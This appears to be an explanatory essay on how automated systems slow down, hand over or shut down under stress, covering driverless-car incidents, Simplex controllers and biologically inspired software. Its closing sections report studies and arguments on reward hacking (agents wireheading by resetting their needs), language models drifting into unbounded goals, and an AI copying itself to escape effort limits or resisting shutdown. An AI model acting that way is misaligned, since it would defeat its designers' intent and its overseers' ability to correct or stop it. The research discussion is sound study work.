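Keeping the original model helps little if it performs badly after the shift. On the hardest stream of corrupted images, the original was right only about 1 per cent of the time. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that in such cases, methods that tie a model to its original pull it towards bad answers, and proposes loosening the tie when the original seems unreliable. Bacteria with severe DNA damage also risk lasting changes to their genes when they resort to error-prone copying. A bacterial population can survive the loss of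 many cells with harmful mutations, but an operator running a single model has no such reserve unless they try permanent changes on a copy first.

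## When should an AI system hand over, slow down or shut down?

A model that answers questions can decline one without changing anything else. For a system that drives a car, runs a boiler or edits files, doing nothing is not neutral. A car, for example, keeps moving while the system waits. Such systems need other ways to respond to unfamiliar conditions, and some of these responses can do more harm than the mistake they are meant to prevent.

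Suppose the office model also controls the heating, and its estimates become unreliable in January. The table lists six responses, roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | In the office | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slower operation | The model may change the setting by only 1 °C an hour | The weather changes faster than that |
| Narrower permissions | It may choose settings only between 18 and 22 °C | The right setting lies outside the range |
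| Asking a person | The caretaker confirms each change | The caretaker is asleep or looks after 40 buildings |
| Simpler fallback | A wall thermostat takes over | The thermostat wastes fuel |
| Safe stop | The boiler runs just enough to keep the pipes from freezing | Staff have to go home |
| Full shutdown | The boiler turns off | The pipes burst |

Shutting down is safe only if it leads to a state that stays harmless for as long as the stop lasts. Turning off a boiler is harmless in July, but in winter the pipes can freeze. If they take ten hours to freeze, the owner can turn off the boiler for a four-hour repair but not for a weekend. Reaching a safe stop can also be risky, since a car on a motorway may have to cross two lanes of traffic to get to the hard shoulder.

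Milder responses keep some of the benefit of the system. Slowing down gives people more time to correct a mistake, and halving a car's speed also cuts its braking distance to a quarter. Regulators can also narrow a system's permissions. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that in November the state barred the company's driverless taxis from freeways only, after they had run into trouble in construction zones on Highway 101. Hodge and colleagues recommend settling such responses before deployment, in a plan that gives the immediate action for each alert, a way to assess its impact and the steps to fix the cause.

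### A simple controller in reserve

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex design in the 1990s for machines whose best controller is too complicated to check fully. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over within a known range of conditions. A decision module, which must also be simple enough to check, hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves that range. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control system has a backup based on the older control laws of the Boeing 747.

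The decision module doesn't judge whether the complex controller is right, only whether the simple one could still rescue the situation. Take a car approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, with a simple controller that brakes at 4 metres per second squared:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × braking rate) = 400 / 8 = 50 metres

If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres. If the module checks the gap ten times a second, it also has to allow for the 2 metres the car can travel between checks. It should therefore switch when the gap falls below 62 metres. Until then, the module can allow the complex controller to do anything except speed up, however strange its inputs. Hysteresis is needed here too. The module should give control back only when the gap is much larger, because otherwise the two controllers could alternate around 62 metres.

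Like the heat shock response, the trigger compares the danger with the capacity to deal with it. But it can fail under distribution shift. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 112 metres, and a module that still switches at 62 metres will switch too late. The simple controller's safety proof holds only under the conditions the engineers assumed.

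Simplex also requires a definition of danger that software can measure. A gap in metres is easy to measure, but nobody has a comparable boundary for bad legal advice, so a language model has no obvious point at which a decision module should take over.

### What counts as a safe stop?

In automated driving, the usual last resort is a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, in which the engineering body SAE defines levels of driving automation. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes it as a condition to which a driver or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

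Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped condition whose risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) proposes a hierarchy of stopping places that might qualify in some circumstances, including an active traffic lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, a car park and the front of a hospital emergency department.

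In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls for a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition". A car at level 4 of the SAE scale must reach that condition without human help, whereas a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that waits for remote help by pausing in live traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

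International rules use the concept too. A draft amendment among the *ADS* documents of UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully driverless systems in June. Two months earlier, SAE's *ADS* (2026) had identified two gaps in the draft's reporting duties. A company would have to report a car that failed to reach the condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with somebody on the way, both of which had already happened in San Francisco.

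### A safe action after a wrong diagnosis

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her. Cruise called this impact unavoidable, but according to Koopman, an outside investigation found that braking as soon as she entered the taxi's lane would have prevented it. The table is based on Koopman's timeline of what happened next.

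| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the taxi already moving |
| 5.8 | The taxi responds to the wheel slip by slowing to a stop |
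| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The taxi dragged her about 6 metres and injured her severely, as Fortune (2024) also reports. Cruise confirmed that the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had misclassified the collision as a side impact. A map error contributed, because the taxi did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane and had no better lane to move to.

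Clearing the road is sensible after a minor collision but terrible if somebody is under the car, so the manoeuvre was safe only if the taxi had diagnosed the collision correctly. It made that diagnosis while its own body blocked much of its sensors' view of the woman. A stressed cell checks again for misfolded proteins at the end of the timer that leads to apoptosis, but the taxi set off after a twentieth of a second without a comparable check.

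A cruder signal, wheel slip, limited the harm. The taxi never detected that it had trapped a person, but it did detect that it was not moving as it should. Without that signal, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. The signal is close to the control-theory definition of stress, in which a system detects that its control is failing, and it stopped the taxi even though the diagnosis was wrong.

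Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after any detected collision. The case for waiting is strong even if it blocks traffic. Suppose moving the car with somebody underneath is 100,000 times as bad as blocking traffic for a minute. Waiting a minute is then worthwhile if the chance that somebody is under the car exceeds 1 in 100,000, and that chance is far higher after the car has hit a pedestrian. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have pushed the designers away from having the car wait.

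Cruise also had to decide whether to keep the rest of its fleet running. A fault in shared software is present in every car, even if only one has met the conditions that reveal it. Cruise kept the other cars running, and its chief executive described the crash as an extremely rare event. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and the company recalled 950 vehicles in November.

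### Many cautious cars at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up and cars waited in the street for answers. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars had few problems early in the blackout, but the requests overloaded the system as the evening went on.

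A simple model shows how abruptly this can happen. It has 800 cars, each of which meets a dark signal every five minutes while moving, and 20 remote workers who each answer 60 requests an hour. Together they can answer 1,200. If demand exceeds this, the queue grows until so few cars are still moving that they produce only 1,200 requests an hour:

moving cars × 12 × share of signals at which they ask = 1,200

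| Share of signals at which cars ask | Cars standing in the queue | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hardly any | About a minute |
| 20% | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 40% | 550 | 28 minutes |

Each request is reasonable by itself, and there is no trouble when cars make requests at one signal in ten. When they make requests at two in ten, more than a third of the fleet comes to a standstill. Protein repair in cells has a similar tipping point.

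*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, repeats figures that Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area, and they stalled 1,593 times for more than two minutes each. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of 62 cars that its own crews or tow trucks had to retrieve and two that first responders moved, while the city's records include at least four moved by first responders. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43.

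The stalled cars then overloaded other services. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stalled car blocked its way. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday, but it warns that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

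Lost communications may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed, though Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue can make delays worse than a lack of staff alone would. Some cars were blocking others, so the best order for answering requests depended on which car was in front, and a system that treats each car separately would not account for this. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

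The disruption continued after Waymo suspended its whole service at 5:55 p.m. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The cars still had to find somewhere to park and return to their depots in waves, through streets without working lights.

Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals need not request help, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This feedforward control prevents the surge in requests, but it gives every car the same information, so a mistaken message could mislead all of them. It also helps only with power cuts. ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes gridlock involving the company's cars during the 4 July celebrations, after which the mayor called for state standards for major events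 and emergencies. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations for which they have no programmed response.

A more general remedy is to give each request for help a fallback in case no one answers. After waiting 30 seconds, a car could pull over if there is a clear space, and otherwise follow the rule for a four-way stop. This default needs exceptions, because after a collision, as in the Cruise crash, the car should stay where it is. KQED reports that from July 2026, a California law also sets a limit on the human side by requiring companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds.

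### When language models hand over

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early system for asking for help at the right moment. A person might tell a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when both a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold, which is set by conformal prediction calibrated on earlier tasks. The robot acts if only one option remains and asks for help if several do.

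If the threshold is 0.2 and the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to the plastic bowl, 0.4 to the metal bowl and 0.1 to doing nothing, both bowls remain as options and the robot asks which one to use. Calibration ensures that the remaining options include the right one at a chosen rate. As usual, this guarantee can fail under distribution shift, when the model may assign 0.95 to a wrong option and the robot won't ask. The design also assumes that somebody is free to answer.

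When agents write software or operate a computer, the program around the model now often requires a person's approval for certain actions, such as deleting files or spending money, whether or not the model is uncertain. This protects against mistakes the model makes confidently, but it can produce so many requests that people approve them without reading. Another option is to consult a stronger model, as CURA did when its alarm sounded.

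Some systems hand requests to a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced a model for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a less capable one. These safeguards address misuse rather than distribution shift, which is a separate problem because familiar requests can be dangerous and unfamiliar ones harmless. Simplex has a similar arrangement, but its fallback is trustworthy because engineers have checked it. A weaker language model is no easier to check in this way than a stronger one, and it will usually handle unfamiliar questions worse.

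In November 2025, Flehmig and colleagues proposed a way to help a person decide when an agent meets something new. It works in three steps:

1. A separate OOD detector watches each stream of data that the agent receives.
2. An alert from any of them triggers a report on how the agent is handling the input, such as its written reasoning.
3. A human operator reads both and then interrupts the agent, lets it continue or starts a cautious fallback.

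In their example, an agent watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. A detector flags an unfamiliar pressure reading. The report shows that the agent has recognised a possible early sign of a leak and already taken a cautious step, so the operator lets it carry on.

The proposal is a concept that has had little testing. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced its decision, and that operators can become desensitised to alerts. They also restrict the method to situations in which nobody has to decide in real time. A hydrogen leak may require such a decision, and in their example the agent's own quick action keeps the plant safe while the operator reads.

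### Stopping halfway through a task

An agent cannot always stop safely partway through a task. For example, an agent may have to pay ten invoices and record each payment. If an alarm stops it between sending the sixth payment and recording it, the books will be wrong, and an agent that resumes from them will pay the sixth supplier twice. Either finishing the job or never starting it would have been better than stopping there.

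Software engineers have partial solutions. A database can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. A bank can reject a second payment with the same reference number. Neither method helps with an email that a customer has already read, where the best available remedy is to send a correction.

Operators can also let an agent finish its current step but not start another. Similarly, when stressed cells slow protein production, ribosomes can still finish the chains they have started. But if the current step is causing harm, such as deleting the wrong files, operators need to be able to stop the agent immediately. The most dependable way is to withdraw its passwords and network access, because this does not rely on the agent's cooperation. Operators may then have to repair the half-finished work by hand.

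### Losing one cell and losing every copy

Apoptosis does little harm to the body when a neighbouring cell can divide to replace the one that died. A single AI system running a ventilator has nothing that automatically replaces it. Its operator can easily keep a spare copy, but the copy has the same parameters and will fail on the same inputs. A useful replacement has to be something different, such as a simple controller or a nurse who still knows how to do the job.

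Stopping every copy of a model at once differs from stopping one because no copy remains to take over. If a hospital, a bank and a warehouse all depend on that model, all three lose service together. Apoptotic computing, a proposal for software that destroys itself unless it regularly receives a signal to continue, carries the same risk because a network failure could cut off the signal to every copy.

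Some programs that spread web traffic over many servers deal with this by removing failing servers but limiting the share they can remove at once. If half the servers appear to fail together, the test may be at fault, and the program keeps using them. A cap suits failures that are only inconvenient, but it is the wrong rule when a fault is dangerous and every copy shares it. This was the case after the Cruise crash, when the fleet could have stood safely in its depots. The Waymo cars were just as harmless once parked, but hundreds of them had stopped in the road.

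## What has been built on the biological model, and did it work?

Since 2000, researchers have explicitly modelled a security system, a colony of simulated agents and several learning programs on homeostasis, stress or cell death. Most of these systems worked roughly as their designers hoped in at least some tests. It is much less clear whether the biology helped, because few tests included a simpler design that could have done the same job. Apoptotic computing and the interoceptive machine framework, an outline for AI systems that regulate their own internal state, are still mainly proposals.

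### Slowing down suspicious programs

Programs open files, send data and start other programs by making requests to the operating system, known as system calls. A program under an intruder's control tends to make these calls in unusual sequences. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes pH, short for "process homeostasis", an extension to Linux that monitors every running program and slows down those that behave abnormally.

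pH first builds a record of normal behaviour for each program, consisting of the pairs of calls that occur close together. A later call counts as an anomaly if it forms a pair with any of the previous five calls that is not in the record. The delay depends on how many anomalies there have been recently:

delay per call = 2^(anomalies among the last 128 calls) × constant

There is no delay if the count is zero. Otherwise the delay applies to every call the program makes, including normal ones. With a constant of 4, four anomalies in a row give a delay of 2⁴ × 4 = 64 hundredths of a second per call. All four stay in the count for 125 calls, which delays the program by at least 80 seconds in total. The delay then halves as each anomaly drops out of the count, until the program returns to normal speed.

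| Anomalies in a row | Delay per call | Time spent at that delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 0.64 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 8 | 10 seconds | 21 minutes |
| 12 | 2.7 minutes | 5.3 hours |

Users will hardly notice the shortest delays, but the longest cause network connections to time out, which in effect ends the program. Because pH counts calls instead of seconds, a program can't clear its record by waiting, as an agent can with an alarm score that decays over time. But pH doesn't repair anything, and it stops delaying the program when the program's behaviour looks normal again.

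pH can also refuse to let a program with too many anomalies start another program, which is an all-or-nothing response. Somayaji and Forrest tested both responses on three attacks that give an intruder full control of the computer. Two targeted SSH, a service for logging in remotely.

| Attack | Anomalies | Delays alone | Refusal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret password built into SSH | 5, across two processes | Intruder logged in, but the connection was very slow | Stopped |
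| Buffer overflow in SSH (oversized input that carries the intruder's own code) | 4 | Intruder gained control, but each call was slow | Stopped |
| Linux flaw, exploited through the mail program sendmail | 47 in one process | In effect stopped, by delays of at least two hours | No effect |

The graded response therefore stopped only one of the three attacks by itself. In the buffer overflow, a quirk in the design made it hinder the intruder more than the formula implies. The intruder's command shell inherited the 0.64-second delay. Because pH had no settled record for the shell, it never updated the count, and the delay became permanent.

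Monitoring slowed the computer only slightly. With delays turned off, building the Linux kernel from source took 727 seconds instead of 702, about 4 per cent longer. A search through all the files on the disk took about 10 per cent longer.

Turning the delays on caused more trouble. On the researchers' own computers, pH slowed down a desktop clock and a battery monitor when somebody moved windows around. It also delayed the X server, which controls the screen, and this sometimes froze the user's whole session. These programs make so many repetitive calls that pH treated its record of them as complete before the record covered their full range of behaviour. Large programs such as the web browser rarely had a record that pH treated as complete, so pH neither delayed nor protected them.

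To cope with lasting changes, pH learns to treat new behaviour as normal. Once a program's total anomalies pass a limit, pH adopts an updated record that includes them. Somayaji and Forrest suggest a limit below 10 on a newly installed system and at least 20 later. If more than 12 of the last 128 calls are anomalies, pH discards the updated record to avoid learning an attack. An intruder could avoid triggering this safeguard by spreading out the anomalies. Somayaji and Forrest acknowledge that pH might learn to accept intrusions.

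They argue for small responses because, they claim, no detector can eliminate false alarms. Computers keep running new software, and the same change to a settings file is legitimate if an administrator makes it and a violation if an intruder does. When the only response is to cut off a user or kill a program, a false alarm does so much harm that administrators leave automatic responses off. A brief delay does little harm if the alarm is false, and pH can lengthen it if more anomalies follow. The smoke detector arithmetic supports this argument, since a graded response limited the harm from most false alarms. The frozen sessions show its limit, because a short delay can do a lot of harm in a program that everything else depends on.

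Somayaji and Forrest did not compare pH with a fixed delay or another kind of graded delay. They mention older systems that use delays without biological inspiration. Unix login programs slow down repeated attempts to guess a password, and computers on an Ethernet network wait exponentially longer after their messages collide. The experiments are good evidence that delays can hinder an attack, but they don't show that homeostasis was a better guide to the design than ordinary engineering.

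### Software that dies by default

Many cells in the body die unless they keep receiving signals from their surroundings. Apoptotic computing, a project that began in 2002, applies this rule to software. In *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, Sterritt and Hinchey proposed it for agents that manage computer systems without an operator. An agent destroys itself when its "stay alive" signals stop, so it doesn't need to receive a self-destruct command. This matters if, for example, the agent is carrying passwords through a hostile network that could block the command.

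The rule would also remove agents that are no longer needed. In one incident, a few years after retiring a computer, operators gave its name to a new machine. Emails up to three years old, which had been waiting on other computers, then began to arrive. A forgotten agent could reappear in the same way and install an obsolete update.

Death by default carries the opposite risk of killing healthy agents when signals get lost. Suppose an agent should receive a signal every minute, and 1 per cent of signals go missing at random. If it dies after one missing signal, it will last about 100 minutes on average. If it dies only after three in a row, it will last nearly two years, but a dangerous agent will keep running for three minutes after its operator stops the signal. A longer network failure will still kill healthy agents.

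Tech Briefs describes a NASA method that lets a system go to sleep or on standby instead of destroying itself. NASA researchers have also considered the idea for a swarm of 1,000 small spacecraft that would explore the asteroid belt. If a damaged worker endangered the mission, a lead craft would withdraw the signal from it, and another worker would take over its job. Both are designs without results. Engineers already had a similar device, the watchdog timer, which restarts a machine unless its software keeps resetting the timer. A fair trial would therefore have to show what the biological version adds.

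### Repair first, then death

Olsen and Siegelmann (2007) report results for HADES, a simulated colony of agents, in *A Multi-Agent System that Attains Longevity via Death*. The agents occupy a three-dimensional grid and copy themselves until there are about 4,000, each with empty space around it. An agent that detects damage to its own rules tries to repair them, and kills itself if repair keeps failing.

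In HADES, an agent occasionally loses the ability to repair itself, then the ability to kill itself, and then the ability to limit its copying. It becomes "irregular" and multiplies without leaving space for others. *Artificial Death for Attaining System Longevity*, an earlier paper on HADES, compares this sequence to the several mutations that precede a tumour.

Healthy agents can respond with two signals. An agent sends "Please Die" when another invades its space, and a dying agent sends "I Died", which reaches twice as far and also prompts its neighbours to die. An agent kills itself after receiving a set number of signals. Irregular agents crowd together while healthy ones keep their distance, so "I Died" mostly reaches irregular agents. The table shows the population after 1,000 steps.

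| When an agent dies | Healthy agents | Irregular agents |
|---|---|---|
| After any two signals | 2,996 | 89 |
| After two signals of the same kind | 2,588 | 105 |
| After two of the same kind, but signalling starts only once there are 1,000 irregular agents | 2,021 | 224 |
| After two of the same kind, but signalling starts only once there are 10,000 irregular agents | 15 | 656 |
| After ten signals of the same kind | 18 | 720 |

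With the "Please Die" signal alone, irregular agents multiplied to about 30,000 and fewer than 400 healthy ones remained. The colony therefore also needed the second signal, a low threshold for dying, and an early start. Even the best rule left some irregular agents. The number of healthy agents stayed well below 4,000, partly because agents died at random almost as often as they copied themselves.

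The comparison provides little evidence about the value of copying cells. All the versions had the same repair rules, so the comparison did not test whether trying repair first was useful. Signalling between neighbours made the difference, but the earlier paper presents that as a new idea, not as established biology. The simulation also assumes that an irregular agent still obeys requests to die, although its own self-destruct rule is broken. A real program that is malfunctioning or under an intruder's control might ignore such requests.

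### Networks that adjust their own learning

A neural network's learning rate sets how much the network changes after each example. A high rate helps it keep up with a changing world, while a low one protects what it has already learned. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a network whose own choices affect its learning rate. They wanted to make the network "vulnerable" to its mistakes, as a living thing is.

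The network learns to recognise handwritten digits. After every 100 examples, it can "ingest" the current digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the learning rate slightly, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raises it. Software tests both options by training a copy of the network on the last 100 examples at each rate, and keeps the rate that gives better accuracy.

To create concept shift, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that pictures of 0 might be labeled "nine" and pictures of 9 labeled "zero". With few or no swaps, the network that adjusted its own learning rate did slightly worse than one with a fixed rate. With a swap every 100 digits, the fixed-rate network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-adjusting one kept improving. A network whose rate varied at random performed erratically, so varying the rate was not enough by itself.

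When fast and slow periods of change alternated, the self-adjusting network raised its learning rate in the fast periods but hardly lowered it afterwards, which may have made it less accurate in the slow ones. It also received the correct label for every example, which rarely happens when a model is in use.

Vulnerability probably doesn't explain the success. In the paper's algorithm, the learning rate moves in the direction implied by the network's own label for the digit, even if that label is wrong. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7, it can only raise its rate, and it does so only if the trial run shows an improvement. A misread digit therefore can't damage the network the way misidentified food might harm an animal. Without that risk, the algorithm is a method for searching for a better learning rate. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare it with Adam, a standard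 method that adapts the size of each update. They also tested only one fixed rate, and a higher one might have coped better with frequent swaps.

Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, uses an artificial stress variable instead. It is a number that rises when an agent does worse than it predicted:

new stress = 0.95 × old stress + 0.05 × shortfall

learning rate = base rate × (1 + 5 × tanh(stress))

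The shortfall is zero if the agent does as well as predicted or better. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the learning rate can reach six times its base value. A stress of 0.2 roughly doubles it, and a stress of 3 raises it almost to the maximum.

The main test was CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. After 500 attempts, the simulation tripled gravity and doubled the pole's mass, and the agent received no signal of the change. The agent with the stress variable recovered in about 45 attempts, and its overall success rate was 76.5 per cent. An agent that used PPO, a standard method of learning from rewards, succeeded 18.6 per cent of the time and never recovered.

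That comparison gave the stress variable an advantage, however. By the time gravity changed, a fixed schedule had cut the standard agent's learning rate to 0.00001, while stress raised the other agent's rate to 0.0018, 180 times as high. Keeping the standard agent's rate constant might have closed much of the gap. Tiwari also tested a version of the new agent with the effect of stress switched off, and it failed after the change in gravity. This is better evidence, but Tiwari gives no figures for the test and does not say whether that version's base learning rate had also declined.

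The stress response did not subside either. It settled at about 4 after the agent recovered, which would keep the learning rate at almost six times its base value. Tiwari attributes this to the high-gravity version remaining less predictable. The formula makes this likely whenever results vary, because results that are better than predicted don't offset those that are worse. For example, if half of an agent's results are 8 points better than predicted and half are 8 points worse, its predictions are right on average, but its average shortfall is 4. Stress then settles near 4 even though the agent has nothing left to correct. Tiwari warns that an agent with an overly sensitive stress response could mistake such noise for a distribution shift.

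### A framework for internal regulation

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as hunger or heartbeat. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews related work and proposes that AI systems should regulate comparable internal variables, such as energy, heat or uncertainty. To qualify, a system would have to meet four requirements:

1. It keeps measurable estimates of its own internal state.
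2. It holds those variables within set limits when conditions change.
3. It tracks its uncertainty accurately and uses it to adjust how it learns, explores or decides.
4. It changes its subgoals when its internal state departs from the desired range.

The framework would also subtract a cost from the reward that the system learns from:

reward = task reward − λ × cost of leaving the desired ranges

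Here λ sets how much the internal state matters. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability. Subtracting a penalty does not guarantee that by itself. If λ is 1 and the penalty for running down the battery is 9, running it down for a task worth 10 still gives a net gain of 1. A designer would need a penalty that rises without limit, or a rule that forbids the action.

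The framework allows opposite reactions to the same problem. A system whose condition is worsening might take fewer risks, or it might explore more to look for a solution. Animals do both, but a designer still has to decide which is right for a particular machine. The four requirements could help researchers test such systems, but the framework has no experimental results yet.

### Are limited goals safer?

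Homeostasis could also shape what an AI system tries to achieve. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), Roland Pihlakas argues that a system which seeks as much as possible of something may pursue it at the expense of everything else. A homeostatic goal has a target instead, and overshooting it is as bad as falling short. With several such goals, the system tries to minimise

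total cost = sum of weight × (actual amount − target)²

Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of food and water. If its goal were to maximise the total, 20 units of food and no water would be as good as 10 of each. If the goal were instead to minimise the sum of squared deviations from the two targets, with equal weights of 1, the unbalanced diet would have a penalty of 100 + 100 = 200 and the balanced one a penalty of 0. Pihlakas expects a system with such goals to stop work once it has reached its targets. It would also have less reason to resist when people change those targets or shut it down.

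A commenter on the essay objected that a moderate system might create an immoderate one. Suppose an AI has the goal of keeping exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, but limits the effort it spends on guarding them. It could easily make a copy of itself without that limit, and the copy would keep working to make the count more certain. Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but replied that it would have a downside for the first system because the copy's side effects would interfere with its other goals. He described homeostasis as necessary for safety but not sufficient. His reply works only if the first system's goals cover the side effects that matter, which the designers would have to ensure.

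Language models do not reliably keep to such targets when told to. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave models simple tasks that lasted many steps, such as keeping one or more quantities near a target. The models often performed well for a long time and clearly understood the goals, but then drifted into increasing a quantity without limit or neglecting all but one goal, particularly when there were several goals. This suggests that instructions alone are not enough, but the study did not test models trained with rewards for staying on target.

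Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents with a homeostatic reward and gave some of them a way to cheat. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small simulated world. Each had three "needs", for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, which started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent earned a reward whenever the sum of their squares, *D*, fell, and lost reward whenever it rose. Over a whole attempt, the gains and losses cancel except at the two ends:

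total reward from needs = *D* at the start − *D* at the end

*D* starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so an agent can earn at most 0.75 from its needs. Some agents could also reset all their needs to zero. Researchers call this wireheading, because it satisfies the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to encourage. The limit should make wireheading a poor substitute for the task. In every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and still reaching the goal.

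Agents with the reset action nevertheless rarely learned the task. Only 2 of 80 training runs succeeded, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. In a second puzzle, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with it and 20 of 20 without it. The failed agents acted almost at random and kept their needs low with occasional resets, for a total reward of about 0.7. One likely reason is that picking up the key gives almost no reward when the needs are already near zero, so the agent loses a hint about what to do next. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents that had no needs, and so never had such hints, solved the first puzzle in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a reset action solved it in only 1 of 20 in the matching setting.

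Without the reset action, agents with needs solved the puzzle in all 20 runs in that setting. Agents whose needs did not grow back learned just as fast, taking a median of about 283,000 steps to first solve the puzzle, compared with 312,000 for those whose needs did. Metoyer therefore attributes the benefit of having needs to the one-time rewards for finding the key and opening the door, which a designer could provide without homeostasis. A conventional bonus for seeing new views also worked better than the need for new views did on its own.

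Needs that grew quickly caused another fault, even without a reset action. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. In replays at a still faster rate, this relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum, so the agents lost more reward than they gained. The habit did not persist in the second puzzle.

These results support part of Pihlakas's argument, since the limit did ensure that agents gained nothing by abandoning the task. But trained agents do not always find the behaviour that earns the most reward, so safe incentives do not guarantee safe behaviour. The agents that failed merely wandered about, and the experiments did not test whether an agent would resist shutdown.

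Penalizing each reset worked better than relying on the limit. With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, 3 of 20 runs solved the first puzzle, and at 0.1 all 20 did, though these agents learned more slowly than agents with no reset action. To set such a penalty, a designer has to know in advance which action amounts to cheating.
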